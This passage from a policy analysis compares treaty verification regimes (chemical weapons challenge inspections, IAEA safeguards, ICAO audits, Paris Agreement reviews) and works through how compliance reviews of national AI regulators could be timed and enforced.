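State X might agree to the review instead, perhaps because its ministers believe the regulator did its job. It could then reject the one reviewer who has run tests on AI models, decline to invite the team and send only the text of its law. The reviewers would know that the law gives the regulator the right powers, but they would have no evidence of how officials used them. If their draft said so, state X could ask them to add a reform it had passed since the complaint, and then argue about the wording. Each request might be reasonable, but after a year there could still be no final report. Even if the two sides agreed on one, state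 X could keep it private.

If state X can veto only entry and access to secrets, the panel opens the case in March without asking its permission. The panel sends the complaint to the government on 1 April but withholds the former official's name. State X has until 1 September to reply. It answers that the regulator did examine the results and that the register is out of date. It refuses a visit, and it will not hand over the file because it contains the company's secrets.

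State X now has to suggest another way to establish the fact. It could bring a copy of the file to its embassy near the panel's office, with everything covered except the model's name, the date the results arrived and the date an official signed the assessment. The reviewers would not have to enter the country or read any test results. If the official signed before the release, the complaint is probably wrong, though the reviewers would still want some assurance that nobody had backdated the file. If the official signed in February, after the release, state X has broken the rule.

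State X might refuse this too. The panel would then have the empty register, the former official's statement and two refusals. It might be unable to find a breach, since the regulator could have examined the results without updating the register. But it could find that state X had not shown that it complied, and recommend that the regulator record every assessment from then on.

The panel sends out its draft on 1 November, and state X has until 13 December to comment. If the panel publishes in January, the case will have taken about ten months. That is optimistic, given how long some Aarhus cases have lasted. A panel with few staff and many complaints would need longer, even if state X met every deadline.

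Governments are also less likely to accept the second clause. Some would stay out of a treaty that let any member of the public start a case against them, and a state that never joins has no duty to answer any case. As a possible compromise, modelled on the Aarhus Convention, an AI treaty could let each new party bar public complaints for its first four years, while other parties and the secretariat could bring cases from the start. State X would then have time to get its regulator's register in order before anyone outside government could complain about it.

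## Can a treaty provide for reviews that a party cannot refuse?

A treaty can make it unlawful to refuse a review if states consent to reviews when they join. But no treaty body can force its way into a site, and most treaties let a state withdraw. Governments have tried advance consent for chemical weapons, nuclear material and civil aviation, with quite different results.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

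Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections cover the sites that a government has declared. Article IX also gives each party the right to request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's jurisdiction or control, declared or not.

The requesting state submits its request to the head of the OPCW and the organization's 41-state Executive Council at the same time. It must identify the site, name the treaty provisions it thinks the other state has broken, and supply the information behind its suspicion. Article IX encourages states to ask the suspected party for an explanation first, but does not require them to. If asked, that party must respond within ten days.

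The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and if three-quarters of all Council members (31) vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. If the Council instead had to approve each inspection by the same majority, 11 members could block one by not voting for it.

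The head of the OPCW picks the team and must leave out nationals of both states. Each party states which inspectors it accepts much earlier, within 30 days of receiving a list of proposed inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*. Most disputes over inspectors should therefore be settled before anyone makes an accusation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the deadlines. The table applies them to a team that lands at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

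| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected state receives notice | 12 hours before the team arrives | Sunday, 8 p.m. |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| The team reaches the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival | Tuesday, 8 p.m. |
| The team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival | Friday, 8 p.m. |
| The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it | 84 hours after it begins | The next Tuesday, 8 a.m. |

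These are the longest times the annex allows, and they apply when the two sides disagree about the site's boundary. At a site the government has already declared, inspectors could begin after 27 hours, according to a timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a guide for American companies.

A suspected state can thus have five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Chemicals may leave traces that last longer than that, and the team can take air and soil samples at the boundary while it waits. An AI developer could delete its logs or send a model's weights to another country in much less time. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving a chemical site but may not search people, so someone could carry out a hard drive in a pocket. In an AI treaty, the duty to preserve logs would have to begin as soon as notice is given, and preferably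 copies would already be stored out of the operator's reach.

### Managed access

Once inspectors are inside, the host can limit what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to the chemicals the convention lists. The host can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

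The host must still allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitution's rules on property and searches. If it doesn't give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may protect national security, but not use this right to hide a breach.

Some of these measures would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. Chemical inspectors can do without a plant's computers because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but in a data centre the computers hold the evidence. If the host logged them off, inspectors would see only the outside of the hardware. Managed access for AI would need to protect the content of a computation while revealing a few facts about it, such as how many chips it used and for how long. That depends largely on verification tools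 that engineers have not yet finished.

The owner of a site may object even when the government agrees. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* (2023) provide that an inspection goes ahead under a criminal warrant if the owner does not consent. With a judge's approval, the state's advance consent therefore applies to private companies too. But the American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a refusal on that ground could put the United States in breach.

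The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, and it goes to every party, so a government that covered up half the site would have to explain this to all the other parties.

### Why no state has requested one

No party requested a challenge inspection from when the convention entered into force in 1997 to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation's more recent work in Syria did not use the procedure either. OPCW (2026) reports that its teams visited eight undeclared locations there with Syrian officials in November 2025 and January 2026, and took 15 samples at three of them.

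By 2020, the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for more than two decades and no party had requested a challenge inspection, even when it suspected a breach. The United States and Cuba each accused other parties of breaches in the convention's early years without asking for an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examined whether a state could request one over the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people.

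According to the OPCW, part of the reason is that governments designed the procedure for a different security and political environment and have since preferred to set up missions for particular cases. Such missions have gone to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom. A government that asks for help on its own territory avoids the hostility of a formal accusation.

An accuser also takes several risks. It has to share information that may reveal how its intelligence services work. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state moved the evidence in time, that state can present the report as proof of innocence. The accused state may also respond with its own request for an inspection. If the Executive Council decides that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it can consider making the accuser bear some of the cost. A government that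 already believes its own intelligence may also see little to gain from an inspection.

The convention does not let the OPCW's secretariat start any investigation, as the secretariat's head reminded governments in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). An investigation can begin only if at least one of the 193 parties asks for it.

When nobody uses a right to inspect, preparations for using it also lapse. Parties have to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years, but by May 2025 only 144 had issued or promised them or had no visa requirement. Fifty-one had not named the airports or border crossings where a team could enter, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies it could use. Each of these gaps could delay a team whose timetable is measured in hours. Funding is also a concern. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reports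 that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some governments from cheating, but nobody can measure how many.

### Nuclear inspections and North Korea

Most nuclear inspections do not require an accusation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states signs an agreement based on a model text from 1972. In routine inspections, the agency compares the state's accounts of its nuclear material with what inspectors count and measure. These inspections happen year after year, so a visit does not imply that anyone suspects the host.

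The IAEA can use a special inspection when routine visits and the state's explanations are not enough for it to do its job. It first consults the state and seeks its agreement to extra access. If they disagree, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states, can decide that access is essential and urgent, and the state must then grant it without delay.

States keep one real power of refusal, which is to reject individual inspectors. The IAEA proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated objections get in the way of inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to the Board. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors but continued to admit others. According to the IAEA, the inspectors Iran rejected made up about a third of the agency's most experienced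 group for the country.

North Korea tested the rule on special inspections soon after its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. US satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown which account was right. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites.

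North Korea refused, saying that these were military sites. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium programme and put off the inspection of the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

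Because North Korea had consented to inspections in advance, the Board could find it in breach within weeks without knowing what was at the two sites. If each inspection had needed its consent, North Korea could have lawfully refused, and the other governments would have had only a suspicion. But the finding did not get inspectors into the sites, and North Korea could use its right to withdraw to bargain. An AI treaty could require a long notice period for withdrawal and keep the duty to admit reviewers in force until that period ends.

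In the nuclear system, the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept these safeguards. They have agreed to offer some civilian facilities for inspection, but they choose which ones. The states with the most dangerous technology therefore gave the least advance consent. The United States and China would be in a similar position under an AI treaty.

### How aviation audits became universal

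The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Its audits are closer to a compliance review than either kind of weapons inspection, because auditors examine whether a government supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control properly. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, did not provide for such audits. The members added them half a century later:

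- In 1996 ICAO began to assess states that asked for it, and kept the reports confidential.
- In 1998 its Assembly, where all members sit, decided on regular audits of every member, and these began in 1999. By 2004 ICAO had audited about 180 states.
- In 2005 it widened the audits from three subjects, namely the licensing of crews, the operation of aircraft and their airworthiness, to almost all its safety standards.
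- In 2006 the heads of the national aviation authorities agreed to publish results. ICAO would name any state that had not consented to this by March 2008.

Even ICAO's universal audits required the consent of the audited state. The Assembly expressly kept that principle when it urged every state to sign a memorandum allowing ICAO to audit it. Almost all states agreed, partly for reasons outside ICAO.

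*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains how other governments give the audits force. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether countries meet ICAO standards, and can bar the airlines of a country that does not. China and the EU have related policies. A government could keep its independence by refusing an audit, but its national airline might then lose its flights to the United States. One country's decision can also influence others. After a Russian charter flight from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh crashed in 2015, the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from the resort, and other governments could take that into account in their own decisions.

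This pressure works best on a country whose airlines fly to large markets, and hardly at all on a country with no such airlines. It also requires the audited state to depend more on the market than the market does on it.

### Inspections in the draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes who can stop them. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus.

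| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the council does not act | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Who can block it | Three-quarters of the council, without the two states concerned | Any council member, even if it is the suspect |
| When the host must give access | Up to 108 hours after the team arrives | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
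| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory, unless the council changes it |

If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, it would need China's vote to inspect the site. The rule would be effective against every party except the two with the most advanced AI. *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a version of the rule that requires only a majority of the council. In a council of two, a majority is both members, so the change would help only after others joined.

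The 24-hour deadline suits AI better than the five days allowed for chemical sites. During those hours, officials from a party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it, but they could not see data leaving through a cable.

The draft's routine controls are harder to avoid. Parties must keep any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a declared facility and accept continuous checks there. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement's technical staff can deny the run if a party does not give them enough access to the training data. If they cannot verify what certain chips are doing, the operator must switch those chips off. A government that refuses access under these rules immediately loses the use of expensive hardware, even if nobody has proved a breach.

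The draft also lets the United States and China monitor each other with their own intelligence services, which requires no vote. Its review article uses tests of AI models to check whether the agreement's limits are still low enough. *ISIA Reviews*, the corresponding article in the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, has the same purpose. Neither version provides for outside experts to review how well a government carries out its duties. Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, which would avoid the council's veto.

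### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues build on the aviation model instead. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, based on whether a country had adopted the international standards for civilian AI and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign officials would have less opportunity to learn a developer's secrets.

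As an example of what countries would have to regulate, the plan suggests licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

Participating states would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would not export specialised chips to those countries. A country could lawfully turn the assessors away, but it would then have no certificate and would lose access to those markets. Trager and colleagues point out that the scheme would not need a treaty giving the organisation special powers, because importing states would act under their own laws.

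They also suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Usually each government hopes that another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. But if one large market left, others could follow as the remaining members found the bans too expensive.

That weakness is serious for AI. Chip export bans could hurt a country that has to import its chips. But if the organisation refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to give up American AI products and would probably look for a reason not to. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to handle it. The plan also leaves out military AI. It seems much more useful for bringing medium-sized countries up to a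 common standard than for disciplining the two leading AI countries.

### Borrowing the nuclear agency's tools

Krawec goes through 24 of the IAEA's tools for evaluating states, looks for an AI equivalent of each, and considers whether and how soon it would be technically, institutionally and politically feasible. The paper discusses three in detail. Krawec takes no position on whether AI needs its own version of the IAEA.

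The most feasible option is a database of public information. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent. Voluntary reporting by companies gets a medium feasibility rating, because it depends on their willingness to report. A compulsory inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states submit, gets a low rating, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it and no such body exists.

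The ratings are lower where more consent is needed. Krawec's method of comparing sources could still help reviewers before any compulsory system is in place. The IAEA checks a state's declarations against its own inspections and public information, so a false declaration has to match both to go unnoticed. AI reviewers could already look for contradictions in public sources and voluntary reports, but they would have no inspections to resolve them.

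### Starting with a framework convention

If governments will not accept compulsory reviews now, they could start with a weaker treaty and tighten it later. One way to do this is a framework convention, which sets out general obligations and institutions and leaves the details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider this perhaps the most tractable way to govern AI internationally, but they warn that many framework conventions have proved ineffective. They therefore favour a hybrid treaty that has a wide scope but also includes, from the start, specific obligations and ways to implement them on issues where states already agree.

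A treaty's first obligations could include compulsory review if its scope were modest. Governments might agree early, for instance, to let outside experts check whether each party has a regulator with a legal mandate and a budget. They could leave visits to data centres for a later protocol.

The aviation audits support part of this plan. They began as voluntary and confidential, and became universal and mostly public within about twelve years. States that had seen how an audit worked had less reason to fear the next one. But ICAO's members made these changes through decisions of their Assembly, without a new protocol. Governments can stay out of a protocol, but the Assembly's decision applied the programme to every member, and a state that held back would have stood out.

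Aviation also started with advantages that AI lacks. Every government wants foreign aircraft to arrive safely, and Trager and colleagues contrast this shared interest with the major powers' diverging interests over AI. The United States had begun its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities in 1992, before ICAO offered any, so states already had a commercial reason to cooperate. The first voluntary assessment came more than 50 years after the Chicago Convention, and a delay that long would be far too slow for AI.

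Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent for using a protocol. In 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and the crisis with North Korea, the IAEA's Board approved a model additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear material. States join it separately, and most have. The ozone treaties are less encouraging. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol only two years after the 1985 framework convention, and it set strict limits on chemicals, but reviewers still need an invitation to visit.

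A mild first agreement does not automatically lead to stricter review. After more than 15 years of anti-corruption reviews, publication will still be voluntary in the next phase. Drafters of an AI convention could write the later steps into the original text, for example voluntary reviews for three years, compulsory ones after that, and publication from the fifth year. A government that disliked the next step would then have to persuade the others to stop it, as a suspected state must under the chemical weapons rules.

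### Would the leading AI powers accept it?

The United States, Russia and China are military rivals, yet all three consented in advance to challenge inspections when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But they had agreed to give up chemical weapons entirely, so an inspector could expose a breach or an unrelated secret, but not a lawful chemical weapons programme. They have no intention of giving up AI, and an inspector at a leading laboratory might see work that is lawful and militarily valuable. Even the draft superintelligence agreement, which assumes that Washington and Beijing have become deeply worried about AI, gives each of them a veto over challenge inspections. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

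A treaty could go ahead without the two leading powers, but its reviewers would then have no right to examine the governments that supervise most frontier developers. The treaty could instead include the two powers but exempt them from review, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the nuclear powers, though other states might resent accepting reviews that those two escape. Or it could ask the two powers to consent in advance only to reviews of their laws and regulators, on a fixed schedule and with managed access to the regulators' files. Their laboratories would stay closed to foreign experts, and neither government would have to accuse the other to start a review.

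## How do the findings enter a review cycle?

The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, is the best example of what can happen to a finding, because it links self-reports, expert reviews, questions from other governments and a compliance committee in one sequence. Its reviewers can publish criticism of a party without that party's approval, but the compliance committee needs the party's consent before it considers significant and persistent inconsistencies in the party's reports. An AI treaty with the same deadlines would take almost two years to get from a self-report to a formal decision, and a developer could release several models in that time.

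### The two-yearly report

Each of the agreement's 194 parties sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. Every two years it must report on its emissions and its progress towards the target. The parties agreed on the rules in December 2018 in decision 18/CMA.1, the text of UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). (UNFCCC is the UN's framework convention on climate change, and its secretariat also serves the Paris Agreement. CMA is the conference where the agreement's parties meet.)

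The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, and the second are due by 31 December 2026. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. By July 2026, 105 of the 119 other parties had submitted everything required, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), which covers the compliance committee's summer session.

The newest figures come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the November climate conference. By 17 November 2026, 140 parties had submitted a first report, expert teams had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties had taken questions from other governments. That left 28 first reports without a completed review six weeks before the second reports were due. The conference could not agree on the draft, as Stiell (2026) acknowledged in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new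 era of delivery*, but the dispute does not affect these figures.

### The expert review

Governments and intergovernmental organisations can nominate experts to a roster. The secretariat picks a team for each report, which must include specialists in each major source of emissions and two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Experts complete a training programme before they take part. They serve in their individual capacity, so this is a third-party review, although governments make most of the nominations. The same team cannot review a party twice in a row.

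A party must accept a review on its own territory for its first report, and for at least two reports in ten years. Developing countries that lack the capacity can choose a review conducted from a central location instead. Even a compulsory visit takes place with the party's consent. This presumably gives the government a say over the dates and programme more than a right to refuse the visit. Costa Rica's reviewers, for example, worked in San José from 20 to 24 October 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report*.

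The reviewers check whether the report follows the guidelines, and consider how the party is carrying out and achieving its target. If the party has departed from a mandatory rule, they make a "recommendation". For optional rules they can only offer an "encouragement". They may not make political judgements, or assess whether the party's target, domestic policies or financial support for other countries is adequate. A party with a weak target can therefore get a good review by reporting on it properly.

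Under similar limits, AI reviewers could point out that a government had left half its regulator's cases out of its self-report, but not that the regulator was too weak to supervise anyone. To allow the second finding, drafters could make having a capable regulator a separate treaty obligation, as Article 26 of the Council of Europe's AI convention does.

The secretariat publishes every final review report, whether or not the reviewed party agrees. Under the anti-corruption convention, publishing a full report requires the party's agreement. A party can mark information as confidential, but should explain why.

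### Questions from other parties

After the review, the party answers questions from other governments in what the agreement calls a facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. Governments can submit written questions on an online platform that opens three months before the session. The party should reply in writing at least a month before the session. It can ignore questions that arrive in the last two months, and it can object that a question is outside the scope. At the session, the party gives a presentation, and any other party can ask more questions. Registered observers can watch but have no right under the guidelines to ask questions.

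A government cannot avoid this stage by withholding its report. If the report is more than twelve months late, the secretariat arranges for the government to take part anyway.

A record 37 countries presented climate transparency reports in June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 evaluation from the University of Maryland, calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that governments and civil society took far less interest in the public stage than the agreement's designers had envisioned. A treaty that relies on embarrassment to change a government's behaviour needs an audience. Rival AI powers would probably read each other's reviews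 closely, but reviews of smaller countries could go as unnoticed as many climate reports.

### The five-yearly stocktake

The parties to the Paris Agreement assess their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. They completed the first in 2023, and the second is due in 2028. Decision 19/CMA.1 of the agreement's rulebook (UNFCCC, 2018) requires the results to have "no individual Party focus". The secretariat combines the national reports into summaries, so a finding about one country can influence the overall picture but cannot lead to a demand that the country change its policy. Governments are supposed to use the results when they set their next targets.

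Parties to an AI treaty could use a stocktake to check whether its rules still deal with the main risks. The five-year cycle used in the United Nations climate process would be too slow, because AI capabilities change much faster than physical trends that take decades. An annual stocktake, based on whatever reviews were ready, would be more useful even if it were less thorough.

### What the compliance committee can take up

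The Conference elects twelve experts to the compliance committee for three-year terms. They too serve in their individual capacity. The committee tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, three-quarters of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. The party concerned can join the discussion but must leave while the committee drafts and adopts its decision.

Under decision 20/CMA.1, a case can begin in three ways:

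- A party can ask the committee to look at its own difficulties.
- The committee must open a case if a party has no current target, misses a mandatory report or does not take part in the questions stage. It does not need consent, but it may not examine the content of any document the party did submit.
- If a party's reports contain "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the guidelines, the committee may take up the matter only "with the consent of the Party concerned". It bases its work on the recommendations in the expert reviews and the party's comments on them.

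A government that submits no report therefore faces a case automatically, but one that submits a seriously misleading report can refuse to consent to a case. This is a poor rule to copy for AI. A government hiding a breach would have an incentive to submit a report that looks complete, on time, and then withhold its consent. The expert reviewers could still publish their criticism, but the finding would go no further in the compliance system.

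The committee opened 208 automatic cases in 2025, mostly because parties had not yet submitted new targets or first reports, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, parties submitted another 75 targets and 13 mandatory reports. The committee's letters and reminders may have helped, although some governments would probably have submitted late without them.

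Twelve parties had still not answered any of the committee's notifications by July 2026. Its members disagreed about whether to name them. The committee decided to invite the twelve to a consultation in September and then discuss naming them in the annual report.

The consent-based route was less developed. By July the committee had considered 43 final review reports, but its members had not agreed on what makes an inconsistency significant and persistent. UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) listed the question again for September. A fault presumably has to recur to count as persistent, and the second round of reports is only now falling due. An AI treaty could save years by defining a serious fault in its text, for instance as one that draws the same recommendation in two successive reviews.

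### Five uses of a finding

The same finding can have quite different consequences, depending on which organ receives it. The table shows the position under the Paris Agreement.

| Use | What can happen | Who decides | Does the reviewed party vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and technical help | Talks with the party, and help in approaching funds and technology bodies | Compliance committee | No |
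| A corrective plan | The committee recommends a plan, and helps to write it if asked | The committee recommends it, and the party draws it up | No, but it can decline |
| A formal decision | A finding of fact that a target or report is missing, or that the party skipped the questions stage | Compliance committee | No |
| A check in the next round | Reviewers give priority to problems from earlier reviews | The next review team | No |
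| Revision of the standards | The parties amend the reporting and review guidelines | Conference of the Parties | It takes part like every other party |

Advice suits a government that wants to comply but lacks staff or money. Under an AI treaty, a small regulator that could not interpret a developer's test results might borrow an engineer for three months. The Paris committee needs the party's consent to pass its recommendations on to funding bodies. This safeguard is reasonable because the party may not want donors to know about its problems.

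A corrective plan needs deadlines. The Paris rules only encourage a party to report on its progress. In July 2026 the Paris committee decided to write again to parties with unresolved cases, particularly those that had promised a target or report by a date they then missed. An AI treaty's committee could require a date and a piece of evidence for each step, such as "by 30 June, the regulator publishes its assessment of every model released since January".

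The Paris Agreement deliberately keeps formal decisions mild. Its committee cannot impose penalties, and it can make findings of fact only about missing documents or failure to take part. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had a stricter purpose, and UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) lists enforcement among its aims. The parties to the Aarhus Convention can declare that a state is not complying, though that state's allies help to decide. An AI treaty could leave that declaration to an independent committee and let the Conference decide only on penalties, without the reviewed party's vote.

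Reviewers can check on a finding in the next round without a vote. Lead reviewers must give priority to problems from earlier reports. A team can recommend that the next review take place in the country, and the party must accept unless it qualifies for the developing-country exception. GREVIO and GRETA also work in rounds and can return to earlier problems. The disadvantage is the wait, which is at least two years under the Paris timetable.

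Findings can also show that a rule is badly written, which may be the case if fifteen of twenty governments misread the same article. SIOFA, a fisheries agreement for the southern Indian Ocean, uses its compliance process partly to find measures that need amendment. The WCPFC, its Pacific counterpart, does the same with measures that governments interpret differently, according to its *20th Regular Session of the Technical and Compliance Committee*. The Paris parties must begin revising their reporting and review guidelines by 2028, based on experience. In the draft agreement against superintelligence, by contrast, tests of AI models prompt such changes.

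Revising a rule is risky because the governments that break it also help to rewrite it. An AI treaty body could reduce this risk by publishing the expert reviewers' advice before the Conference meets, so that a government wanting to weaken the rule would have to argue against that advice openly.

### A dated timetable for an AI treaty

Suppose an AI treaty with the Paris deadlines had been in force for some years, and a party submitted its self-report on 31 December 2025. The report covers how the party's regulator supervised AI developers in 2024 and 2025.

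| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | The party submits its self-report |
| 5 January 2026 | The secretariat and the party agree on a review week |
| 2 February | The secretariat appoints the reviewers |
| 16 March | The reviewers send their first questions |
| 13–17 April | The review week takes place, and the party receives draft recommendations |
| 17 June | The reviewers send the draft report |
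| 17 July | The party sends its comments |
| 17 August | The reviewers finish the report |
| 23 November | Other parties question the government |
| March 2027 | The compliance committee takes up the case |
| September 2027 | The committee adopts its findings and recommends a corrective plan |
| November 2027 | The Conference decides whether the party is in breach |

The steps up to August follow the Paris rules, which require the dates to be agreed at least 14 weeks before the review week. After that week, the rules allow two months for the draft, one for the party's comments and one for the final text. The later dates are based on two committee meetings and one Conference a year. The timetable also depends on the party being unable to block the case by withholding consent.

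The final report would come after seven and a half months, the committee's findings after about 20 months and the Conference's decision after about 23. By then, the oldest events in the self-report would be almost four years old. In practice, the Paris process has often been slower. Costa Rica's review week, for instance, came almost ten months after the deadline for first reports.

AI developers work much faster than this timetable. Anthropic announced two new models on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, two weeks before the timetable would let other governments ask their questions. The METR review published four days earlier covered the models that existed on 15 July, so even reviewers working with a single willing company were behind its newest release within a week.

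That July date and the November release are just under four months apart. If a developer released a new leading model every four months, starting at the end of April 2026, it would release one before the reviewers finished their report in August and a total of five before the Conference's decision in November 2027. If the Conference then gave the government six months to correct the fault, the total would reach seven by the deadline.

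The delay matters less for findings about lasting problems than for findings about a single model. If the regulator has no legal power to demand test results, that will matter just as much for later models, and changing the law takes time anyway. But if officials failed to examine a dangerous model before its release, a decision two years later does almost nothing for the people put at risk. The treaty therefore needs a faster process for individual models, while the two-yearly review can concentrate on laws, budgets and staff.

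### Rolling reports

One remedy is for the government to report events as they happen, entering each new model, completed assessment and penalty in a register within 30 days. Its self-report every two years could then be a short summary. Reviewers would see a missing assessment within weeks. The Paris Agreement already has a public register of climate targets, which the committee consults at every meeting. In July 2026 the committee used the register to close the cases of ten parties that had submitted new targets since March.

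Rolling reports are a burden on officials. Many countries said in the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) that their first climate reports had taken significant time, money and staff. Many depended on foreign consultants or on a few trained people, whose knowledge was lost when they left. Small island states also complained that the reporting tools suited larger or higher-emitting countries. An AI treaty could avoid much of this burden by limiting rolling reports to countries where companies develop frontier models or run very large data centres. The other parties could confirm once a year that they had nothing to report.

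A register also gives a government a new way to mislead reviewers, since officials can record an assessment they barely carried out. Reviewers would still have to check a sample of the files.

### Urgent reviews after an incident

The Paris cycle contains no urgent review, perhaps because few climate breaches require an answer within weeks. An AI treaty could provide for one after a serious incident. Suppose that on 1 June an AI agent shuts down several hospitals' computer systems:

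1. By 4 June, the government notifies the secretariat and orders the developer to keep all its logs.
2. By 11 June, a standing panel decides whether to open a review. The government has no vote.
3. By 9 July, the government answers written questions about how its regulator had supervised the model.
4. By 30 July, it receives the draft report, and it has two weeks to comment.
5. By 28 August, the panel publishes its findings.

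A review after an incident would take less than three months. The reviewers would examine only whether the government had done what the treaty required before the incident, and whether it should act immediately. They would not try to explain everything that went wrong with the model. They would still need consent to enter the country or see secrets, unless the government had given it in advance.

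A fast review is more likely to contain mistakes, because a police investigation may still be under way and the developer may not yet know what caused the failure. The panel could call its findings provisional and correct them in the next full review. It would also have to pay technical specialists to be available at a few days' notice.

A government may call an incident minor to avoid a review. The treaty could instead require a review when an incident has certain effects, such as deaths, a hospital closure or financial damage above a fixed sum. It could also let other parties and members of the public report incidents. If the threshold were too low, the panel would spend its time on ordinary software failures.

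### Short follow-up reviews

A follow-up review checks whether a government has corrected one particular fault. Its timetable could follow that of the Paris Agreement's simplified review. In years without a full report, the secretariat has six weeks to draft an assessment of a country's emissions data, the country has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat has four more to publish the final version. The process takes 14 weeks and does not require a visit.

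In the AI timetable, the reviewers finish their report on 17 August 2026. Suppose they find that the regulator keeps no record of its assessments, and the government promises to correct this by 30 November. A follow-up review that begins on 1 December could be published by 9 March 2027. The compliance committee would then know, before it spent six months on the case, whether the government had kept its promise.

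Follow-up reviews cost little because they cover so little. The secretariat's staff could confirm from documents that the regulator now has a register, but an outside expert would have to judge whether the regulator's assessments were good. A government could also correct the one fault under review and neglect everything else, so follow-up reviews cannot replace full ones.

### Paying for faster reviews

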